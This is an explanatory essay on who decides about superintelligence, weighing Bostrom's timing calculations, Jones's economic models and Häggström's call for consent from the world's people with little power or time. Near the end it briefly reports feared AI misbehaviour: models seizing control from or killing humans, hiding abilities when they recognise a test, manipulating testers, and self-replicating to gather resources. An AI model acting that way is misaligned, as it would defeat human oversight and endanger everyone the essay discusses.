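# Representing people with little power or little time in decisions about advanced AI

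## Who decides about advanced AI, and who is left out

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society and the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its most extreme form is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. A few companies and governments now make most of the decisions about whether and how such systems arrive, and the results could affect everyone alive. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, illustrate the problem with a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk that developing such AI ends in catastrophe, but nobody has asked her about it. Writers on AI ethics and governance who all claim to have people like her in mind disagree about what the people imposing that risk owe her in return (a vote, a delay, money,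 a cure that comes in time).

### Little power, little time

The girl belongs to a low-power group, meaning people with little influence over how others build, govern and distribute a technology. People can be in this group because of poverty, nationality, age or legal status. 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, reports that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Even fewer people have influence over AI than have influence in general. A pensioner in Peru may vote in every Peruvian election but have almost no say over a company in California. Low power is therefore a matter of degree, and most of humanity could be described as having low power over AI.

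A short-horizon group consists of people who expect to live only a few more years, or whose needs are so urgent that distant benefits are worth little to them. It includes the very old and the gravely ill. It also includes a family that cannot pay for food this month, even if everyone in it lives to ninety, because a gain in 2045 does not relieve their hunger now.

The old, the sick and the poor can want different things from advanced AI, so a policy defended in the name of "the vulnerable" could serve some of them at the expense of others. A billionaire with terminal cancer has plenty of power but almost no time. He can fund a laboratory or call a minister, and if AI might produce a cure, he has every reason to want it this year. A six-year-old in a poor country may have sixty years ahead of her but has no power. She has time to wait for a safer technology, but no way to ask anyone else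 to wait. A poor eighty-year-old patient needs a cure as urgently as the billionaire does, but has no more say than the child.

On average, people with little power also have less time left to live. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations. The gap in remaining years is smaller among people now alive, because poor countries have younger populations, but the typical poor person can still expect to die sooner than the typical rich person.

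### Four decisions and the people who take them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, help decide how fast to develop advanced AI, when to release it, what rules apply to it, and who receives the gains. There are few of these companies. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

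Nobody fully controls the pace of development, which makes it the hardest of the four to attribute to anyone. Bostrom notes that the arrival of a new level of capability depends largely on how hard the technical problems are and on investment driven by fierce competition. As a result, there is no meeting about the pace of AI that a person without influence could ask to join. Company leaders or officials could more plausibly choose to pause between having a system and deploying it.

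AI companies and, since the summer of 2026, the White House decide whether new models are released. Part of the argument goes on inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. In government, an executive order of 2 June stated that it created no mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. At the government's request, OpenAI replaced its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for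 frontier models and declined to publish it.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration on much else, calls this licensing in all but name, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Whether or not that label fits, the events show that the president's officials can hold a model back or let it through, and that outsiders cannot read the criteria they apply.

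Rules for the companies' own conduct come mainly from an agreement between the companies and the same officials. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) reports that the companies met the president's AI task force on 3 December 2026 and set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance. These are formal checks, but each company hires its own auditor and the committee is part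 of its own board. People who bear the risk but don't work for, invest in or govern one of the six companies have no part in the arrangement.

A developer also writes rules for the model itself. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, a long statement of what its model Claude should value and how it should act. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits the document for its candour but objects that Anthropic decides what it contains, and argues that being open about a private decision does not make it a public one.

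The most important talks between states about AI are between two people, Presidents Trump and Xi. In Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, at a summit that brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Other countries can speak in United Nations bodies, but those bodies took no part in the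 talks between Trump and Xi.

The reported terms of the accord deal with safety and contain nothing on who benefits from AI. By default, that depends on prices, shareholdings and tax law. Customers who can pay get the product, owners get the profit, and a government that taxes either can pass some of the revenue on to its own citizens. The girl in Azerbaijan is unlikely to be a customer or an owner, and she lives outside the countries that would collect most of the tax. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has said that if most of the value from AI goes to a handful of companies on the American West Coast, "that is a failure". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as an example of one thing people mean by democratising the technology.

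### Distinctions on which the dispute turns

Seger and colleagues show that people mean at least four things by that phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider distribution of the profits, and wider control over decisions about it. Having a say requires control, while use and profits give people a share of the benefits. The girl could receive a yearly payment from an AI company without having any influence over it, and her country could send a delegate to vote on safety rules even if nobody in her village could afford the product.

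Giving the public a say over AI can also conflict with giving more people access to it. If the public prefers to restrict a risky kind of model, fewer people get to use or modify that model. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people need the tool, and a malicious user could design toxins with it, so it may be wise to let only selected researchers use it and to make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

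People can also have more or less of a say. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats the control of AI as a problem of collective choice, separates the questions of who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to collective input, and how that input influences the outcome. If a company surveys ten thousand people and then does as it likes, they have participated without gaining any influence over the outcome.

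Prudential interest, meaning what would be best for a person's own life, also differs from stated preference, meaning what that person says when asked. Bostrom's calculations concern prudential interest, and he lists reasons why the two may differ. People hold different beliefs about how risky AI is or how good life after it would be. An old man may want slower progress for the sake of a grandchild. Some people care about generations not yet born, some misjudge their own interests, and some give the answer that sounds respectable. Better information might correct a false belief about the risk, but the old man's love for his grandchild is not a mistake, and anyone who overrides his wish in the name of his "true" interest is replacing his values with simpler ones.

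The mathematician Olle Häggström argues this point against Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*. He suspects that if you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking for a life of a thousand years, they would find the question absurd and wouldn't name a number. This is a guess, not backed by a survey. But if he is right, someone who pushes ahead on behalf of people's interests does so against their expressed will.

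Whether to delay superintelligence can depend on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, we judge choices by their effect on people who exist now; on an impersonal view, we also count all possible future people. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths (a very large supposition), and that a year's delay would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With some eight billion people alive, the delay would save eight million of them in expectation, but 62 million would die in the meantime, so delay is worse on the person-affecting view. Bostrom and colleagues estimate, however, that the reachable universe could one day support something like 10<sup>35</sup> human lives. On the impersonal view, the same cut in risk would therefore save about 10<sup>32</sup> lives in expectation,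 vastly more than the 62 million lost. Delay can also be better on the person-affecting view. If the year cut the risk by a full percentage point, it would save 80 million existing people in expectation, more than the 62 million who would die.

A person may speak for herself or have a proxy speak for her. Children, the very ill and people with dementia often have no alternative to a proxy. Proxies get things wrong, and at least one study suggests that they underestimate how much people value their remaining time. Bostrom cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged eighty and over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month, and the surrogates who were to decide for them systematically underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. The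 study concerned health, not AI, but a philosopher or official who speaks for the world's old people has a harder task than these surrogates, who each spoke for a particular patient.

Governments are proxies as well. Whether a poor country's diplomat speaks for its citizens depends on whether they chose their government, which is doubtful for the almost six billion people without free and fair elections. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the prospect of a new kind of proxy: AI agents that know their users' preferences and attend public deliberations in their place. These agents would make participation far easier for people who lack the time or schooling for it, but those people would then rely on the AI industry's own products to represent them in decisions about that industry.

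### Five positions

Five positions address what people with little power or little time can claim. Bostrom argues that accepting a considerable risk of catastrophe to have superintelligence soon is often worthwhile for people alive today, above all for the old, the sick and the poor. Haggstrom wants developers to hold off until a solid majority of the world's population has consented. Advocates of public deliberation, as represented by *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, want ordinary people to take part directly in drafting the principles that govern AI. *Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) calls for an equal seat for experts from developing countries and for institutions to help those countries build their own AI sectors. Bostrom and colleagues hold that everyone put at risk by the transition to advanced AI should receive a reasonable portion of the benefits if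 it goes well.

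## The case for building it sooner, for people who cannot wait

Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that opponents of rapid AI development sometimes make, because someone who declines to play goes home safe, whereas everyone now living will die within decades without a radical change in medicine. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. If the patient refuses, his chance of dying on any particular day is small, but he can expect to live only several more months. If he agrees, he may die on the operating table, or he may gain many years in better health. His best choice depends on his attitude to risk, how good his life is now, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available soon.

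Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation. He supposes that, if it worked as intended, superintelligence could speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He argues that, if we count only people who exist now, launching it fairly early would often be worth the risk, even if the chance of extinction is as high as pessimists think.

### Now or never

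The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would face the same risk of death as a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country today, which is about 0.07% a year. If that risk stayed constant, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

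Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability x. Each person can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life with the launch, against 40 without it. Launching gives people more expected years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That figure is so high almost entirely because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would drop to 33%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good, and so counted double, the limit would rise to 67%. These are break-even points, at which a person who cared only about her own expected lifespan would be indifferent. They also apply to a choice that few people expect to face, because developers could launch later, after more work on safety.

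### How long to wait

Delaying advanced AI lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people die in the meantime. For a single person, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than roughly her own chance of dying that year.

Bostrom makes this exact with four quantities. A person's yearly risk of death is m<sub>0</sub> before the launch and m<sub>1</sub> after a successful one. The probability of catastrophe is p<sub>0</sub> if the launch happens today, and safety work lowers it at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is p<sub>0</sub> exp(−rt). If the launch happens at time t, the person's expected remaining years are:

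E(t) = [1 − exp(−m<sub>0</sub>t)] / m<sub>0</sub> + exp(−m<sub>0</sub>t) × [1 − p<sub>0</sub> exp(−rt)] / m<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance that she is still alive at time t, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1/m<sub>1</sub> years she gains if it does. To find the best moment, we differentiate with respect to t, set the result to zero, and cancel the common factor exp(−m<sub>0</sub>t). This leaves:

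p<sub>0</sub> (m<sub>0</sub> + r) exp(−rt) = m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>

Solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) ln[ p<sub>0</sub> (m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Waiting is therefore better than launching immediately only if the initial risk p<sub>0</sub> is greater than (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r). In that case, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to that level.

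For example, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (so r is about 0.105) and m<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400, the formula gives these results for people with different amounts of time left.

| Expected years left | Yearly risk of death before launch | Waiting pays if initial risk is above | Best wait at 20% initial risk | Best wait at 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 13% | about 4 years | about 13 years |
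| 40 | 2.5% | 19% | about 8 months | about 9 years |
| 10 | 10% | 48% | none | about 4 months |

The middle row shows that the 97% limit is little help in deciding when to launch. At an initial risk of 50%, launching today would be better for an average person than never launching, but waiting nine years would be better still.

The best delay is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace. At an initial risk of 20%, a person with 40 years left should not wait at all if the risk falls by 5% a year, because waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the time. She should wait about three years if it falls by 20% a year, but only about fifteen months if it falls by 90% a year, because most of the safety work is soon done. Across his tables, Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Otherwise, the best delay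 is usually under ten years.

He also tests assumptions that make people more cautious. If a person cares 3% less about each further year into the future, centuries of extra life lose much of their value, and the eight-month wait in the table grows to more than two and a half years. People may also value a tenth extra decade less than a first, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. When he includes that kind of caution, at a strength taken from research on health choices, the best delays lengthen somewhat but the general pattern holds.

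### The death rate in the formula

One simplification with a much larger effect is that the formula gives each person the same chance of dying every year, however old she gets. Economists call this the "perpetual youth" model. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis of how the prospect of extinction affects the weight people give to the future, builds on the same model and describes it as elegant but not fully realistic.

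If the risk of death didn't rise with age, people with an average of 40 years left would die at a rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the coming year among some eight billion people. The actual number is 62 million, or less than 0.8%, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die soon, so a short delay harms them far less than the formula implies.

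If we put the real death rate into the same equation, waiting is worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 6%, rather than the 19% the formula gave. At an initial risk of 20%, the best delay for the world's current population becomes roughly a decade, rather than eight months. The difference is even greater for the young. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country may have 60 years left, but her chance of dying this year is about 0.07%, the same rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will secure for everyone. Considering only length of life, she has no reason to hurry until she starts to age.

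None of this helps a patient with a year to live, who does face a high risk of death in the near future. Under the formula, he should wait only if the initial risk is above 90%. For the average person, the case for speed is therefore weaker than Bostrom's figures suggest. It is about as strong as he says for the gravely ill and weakest for healthy young people, so the conflict between these groups is sharper than the table suggests.

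### Who should want it sooner

Bostrom devotes a section of his paper to the conflict. He argues that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch because they may not live to see a later one. The poor and the miserable should also prefer it, other things being equal, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

We can put numbers on the second reason. Suppose a person has 40 years left and discounts the future at 3% a year, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, as before. If the launch would make her life longer but no better, she should want to launch immediately when the risk is below 15%. If her life would be twice as good, the limit is 25%, and if it would be ten times as good, 32%. No improvement raises the limit above 34%, because once the improvement is large enough, her main concern is surviving to enjoy it, which gives her reason to let the risk fall first.

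Bostrom then adds a moral argument to these prudential ones. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A poor woman would probably get more out of a hundred dollars than a rich man would. Even if he would benefit just as much (he is out of cash and needs a taxi home), on this view she has the stronger claim because her life is going worse. A planner who accepts this would give extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor. Since their interests favour an earlier date, the best date for the world as a whole would become earlier.

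Bostrom considers four ways to measure how well off a person is in years of life. Whether old people count as badly off depends on which measure we use.

If we look at the years a person has left, the old are plainly worse off than the young, and prioritarianism favours speed.

Bostrom rejects the view that old people's interests should count for less because they have been lucky enough to live longer already. He gives the example of a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who both have a genetic disease that will kill them at thirty. There is one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to fifty. It seems implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time.

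Counting the total length of each life treats those two patients equally. In wealthy countries it also gives somewhat more weight to the old than to the young, which again favours speed, because children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. If recent trends continue, people around eighty will have the shortest total lives of anyone now alive, though the few centenarians have already lived longer than a newborn can expect to. In poor countries many children die in infancy, which has the opposite effect, and Bostrom leaves open what the result is there.

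The fourth measure, which he calls the "full cup", would change the conclusion by moving the best launch date significantly later. On this view it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much beyond seventy adds little, as if a life were a cup that can hold only so much. An eighty-year-old would have little to gain from superintelligence, while a child could lose most of a normal life to a failed launch.

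Bostrom argues that the full cup is attractive only because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and the loss of abilities. If medicine restored an old woman and her friends to youthful health, why should her next decade be worth less than the one before? This is a good answer to anyone who thinks old people have had enough because their lives have become hard. It is less effective against someone who thinks a life can be complete, as a story can, and that more years would not improve it even in good health.

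The argument is weaker for the poor than for the old. Bostrom relies on poor people being able to expect, on average, to die sooner. But the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, and a young, poor population can have fewer deaths per head in a given year than an old, rich one, even though its members die at younger ages. Teenagers in a poor country have a reason to want speed if life after the launch would be much better for them, but they have much less reason to want it for the sake of survival.

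In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom considers what could happen if the people deciding when to build advanced AI were never very old or very sick. Each generation of them might find it prudent to wait for decades, and by then a new generation with its own reasons to wait would have replaced it. He compares this to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

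His own formula does not lead to endless delay if safety keeps improving. In the example above, decision-makers who always had 60 years left would still launch after about four years, because the risk would have dropped below their limit. But the footnote's point about representation is fair, because if people with a short time to live have no part in the decision, it will be made entirely by people who don't bear the full harm of waiting.

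### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom thinks the usefulness of a year of safety work depends on when it happens, which the formula has not accounted for so far. He divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build the system, so researchers have to study weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. In the second, the system exists but its developers have not yet released it widely. They can test it in confined conditions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to help with the safety work.

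He expects very rapid progress on safety in the first weeks or months of the second phase, followed by about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then a long period in which little improves. A month of delay is therefore most useful just after the system becomes available. Even at the high death rate in the formula, a person with 40 years left has only about a 0.2% chance of dying during that month. If the first months of testing cut the risk of catastrophe by several percentage points, a pause at that stage is well worth that risk. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since in many of his scenarios it is best even to speed up the first phase to reach this productive period earlier.

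How long developers should wait to launch a system once they have built it depends on what they learn while waiting. In a further model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows whether the new system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Developers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. A very dangerous system therefore fails repeatedly, but the tests are little help in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is to launch soon after a run of passes and wait after failures, and the expected delay is usually no more than a year or two. This plan assumes that those in charge would hold back a system that failed, even though a rival might be only months behind.

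Bostrom gives more arguments against pauses than for them. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later. Development may move to military programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban may become permanent. He prefers a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months, so such a pause would be short.

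Bostrom declines to recommend any policy, pointing out that an ideal pause may be out of reach and that a measure to change the date would have other effects. Haggstrom calls one of his disclaimers, that he is only adopting the perspective of existing people, "a kind of deniability clause". It lets Bostrom answer critics of the case for haste by saying he merely worked out what follows from one moral view. The complaint has some merit, because Bostrom offers his nautical slogan as a practical upshot for anyone who wants one, and a minister who read only the abstract would come away with advice to move quickly. Still, the calculation is better judged by whether its assumptions hold than by whether a careless reader may misuse it.

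### Money, cures and the price of risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reached related results before Bostrom by a different route. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year it is used. How long society should run it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If it loses value faster, at a rate many economists find more realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start the AI in either case.

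In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single gamble, taken when AI is adopted. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly, as before, growth of 10% a year would justify an extinction risk of no more than about 5%. Even infinite wealth would justify only 7%, because buying more things can improve life only so much. But if AI also halved the yearly risk of death, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would jump to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones described this jump as the surprise in his results.

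Two researchers who used different models thus agree that the best argument for taking large risks rests on cures. That argument applies more to dying patients than to families who cannot pay for food. But Jones also finds that the poor should be more willing than the rich to take risks for higher living standards. He estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to the average American. For someone who consumes half as much, his formula with the faster loss of value gives only two and a half times their own yearly consumption. At 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the AI is worth using for anyone whose multiple is below five, so the poorer person should accept the risk and the average American should not. The calculation assumes, however, that the poorer person's consumption would also grow by 10% a year.

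Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to allow for a pause devoted to safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. Houlden found that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risk, because people who can get richer anyway have less to gain from AI.

The interests of living people also support spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national income per head. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.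 Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that the kind of cost-benefit analysis governments already use justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

In Bostrom's formula, this spending would raise r, the yearly rate at which the risk falls. If the initial risk is 20% and a person has 40 years left to live, doubling r from 10% to 20% would lower the risk at her best launch date from 19% to 10%. She would wait longer for the launch, but her prospects would be better. Anyone who wants an early launch for the sake of the old and sick therefore has a strong reason to pay for safety work now. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also reports the argument that faster technological progress can itself improve safety by bringing protective technologies forward. That may hold for technology in general, but it helps little if the most dangerous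 system arrives before the means to control it.

### Cures that come late, or never

In the formula, everyone's risk of death drops at the moment of launch, but real medicines take longer to reduce deaths. Bostrom says AI systems just short of superintelligence would probably not reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. He does not apply the same delay to treatments invented by superintelligence, although somebody would still have to test, make and deliver them.

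A delay between the launch and the treatments hardly changes the best choice for a person with ten years left. If the treatments reach her ten years after the launch, the formula's death rate gives her only a 37% chance of living to receive them, but 37% of 1,400 years is still more than 500 years. Doubtful access does not overturn the argument either, because the possible gain is so large. If a person with 40 years left has a one in ten chance of ever getting the treatments, launching is still better than never launching as long as the risk is below 77%.

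The argument fails for someone whom the treatments never reach and whose life does not improve in other ways. The launch exposes her to the risk of catastrophe and gives her nothing in return, so she should accept no risk. The argument is also much weaker if the treatments are ordinary ones. If they add 20 years, a person with 40 years left should wait whenever the initial risk is above 6%. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would get the benefits, noting only that citizens of the leading country and those who take part in a successful launch might gain more than others. That question may be decisive for the poor, and the answer depends largely on how long new medicines have taken to reach them in the past.

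Several readers who debated the paper with its author online thought it left out other outcomes, including a future worse than death. If a few powerful people made superintelligence obey them and no one else could resist, the powerless might live for a very long time in conditions they could not escape. Another reader replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to keep human servants once machines did every job better, though this does not rule out cruelty or a taste for domination. Under the formula, a launch is a success if people survive and live longer, but people who already have little power have particular reason to ask what those longer lives would be like.

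Readers also complained that Bostrom pays too little attention to extending life by other means. He says it might make sense to delay superintelligence by 50 years if people became confident that some other advance would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, because most people now alive could then expect to live that long. But he does not estimate how likely such an advance is. The more likely it is, the less the old and sick depend on superintelligence, and a medical programme that used narrower AI could serve them without putting everyone else at risk.

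### A 97% chance of losing everyone

The best-known objection from that debate starts from another footnote, where Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. One reader applied this to two cases. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives a long life. In the second, 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% live long lives. Each person's expected lifespan is the same in both cases, so the formula gives both the same value. Yet almost anyone would regard the second as mass murder for the benefit of a few. The reader argued that the first is, if anything, worse, because the survivors in the second could have children and rebuild.

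Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level of risk. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. Random killing would also leave a few people with enormous gains while the rest lost everything, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

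These replies are reasonable, but each relies on something the formula leaves out. If the difference between killing and letting technology advance matters, then it also matters who launches superintelligence and whether they had the right to take the risk. The objection also applies to the more refined timing rule. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the rule implies that a person with 40 years left should launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Jones concedes the same weakness in his own work. His models treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, and he notes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify lower limits on risk.

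### What living people care about

Even if we count only existing people, we still have to decide what is good for them. Bostrom mostly measures this by the length and quality of their own lives. An old man might favor waiting for his grandchild's sake, and a young woman might favor hurrying for her grandparents' sake, but Bostrom suspects that the two roughly cancel out. Haggstrom objects that this covers only affection between people who are already alive. He also cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves out that concern even though he is an existing person.

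Bostrom's online critics made the same point, that people want their children to thrive and the world to go on. One critic said that a view indifferent to extinction was no basis for public decisions. He argued that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to lead a happy life. A defender of the paper replied that people's behaviour suggests otherwise, pointing to falling birth rates, political debate that is mostly about the living, and people working much harder for their own families than for distant descendants. Bostrom agreed that people have wider concerns. He described the interests of existing people as one voice in a "moral parliament" and said he would not endorse that view as the whole truth.

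Even a modest concern for the future is enough to change the recommendation. In the earlier example, with an initial risk of 20%, a person with 40 years left can expect 1,121 years of life if the launch comes at the best time, eight months from now. Waiting four years instead would shorten her expected lifespan by about 16 years, or less than 2%, and reduce the chance of extinction from 19% to 13%. If she would give up a tenth of her expected lifespan for the sake of later generations, she should be willing to wait almost eleven years, when the risk would be about 6%. She could prefer the longer wait even if her defender is right that she cares far more about her own family than about strangers in the year 3000.

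A patient with months to live loses much more than others from the same delay. He may be willing to accept that loss, or he may think that others have no business asking him to. Haggstrom, who wants consent first, calls it a kind of paternalism to override people's wishes in the name of their real interests. Bostrom's own comparison to surgery also supports getting consent, since a surgeon who was sure that an operation would help would still have to ask the patient.

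## The case for waiting until people have agreed

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) argues for asking people first, using the example of a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with her two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. She says no, as almost anyone would.

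Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5. Like the driver, Altman could offer a benefit but risked a disaster, since a sufficiently capable model might try to take control from humans or even kill them. Häggström thinks three differences each give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has. The passenger knows the odds, but nobody can reliably estimate them for a new AI model. The potential benefits and harms of AI are also far greater. And the driver asked the passenger, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

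The difference in stakes does not obviously support that conclusion. A 1% risk of death takes about five months off the expected life of someone with 40 years left, so no sensible person would accept it to save five minutes. In Bostrom's calculations, the passenger could gain centuries, although GPT-5 was a commercial product and not a cure for ageing. If she were taking a dying child to hospital, she might well tell the driver to jump, but he would still have to ask her, whatever he thought her answer should be.

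Physicists took a comparable risk with the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some on the Manhattan Project could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question, found ignition very unlikely, and closed their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test without knowing, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate and gather resources on its own, and called for more research, but OpenAI still released the model.

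### How small risks add up

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to give a figure but says his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated the danger at 10 to 25%.

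Even a one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes that number seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also does not rest his case on future generations, which he has come to see as a detour in the argument, since by 2030 AI might kill people who are alive today. His case for waiting can therefore start from people now alive, as Bostrom's case for speed does.

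A 2% limit on the risk of extinction from AI development as a whole is much stricter than a 2% limit for each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, independently of the others, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk to 2% over 35 releases would mean limiting each one to about 0.06%. Several companies release new models every year, so 35 releases would not take long.

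This arithmetic overstates the danger in one respect, because the risks are not independent. If a model causes no disaster, that is some evidence that a slightly stronger one built in the same way won't either. This evidence is weakest when a new model is much more capable than the last, which is probably also when the risk is highest.

Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he argues that their present tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation that a model will meet in use. A model that can recognise a test can also hide its abilities. Testing is itself dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people, because the testers have to run it before they know whether it is safe.

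### Everyone's veto

Häggström would object even if developers proved their systems safe. He expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it unjust to do this to people without their consent.

Medicine is the obvious model for requiring consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how doctors long assumed they knew best, until the idea that patients should control their own care replaced that assumption during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in medical research. Individual consent works in medicine because a surgeon can operate only on the patients who agree, but a developer cannot launch superintelligence so that it affects only the people who agree.

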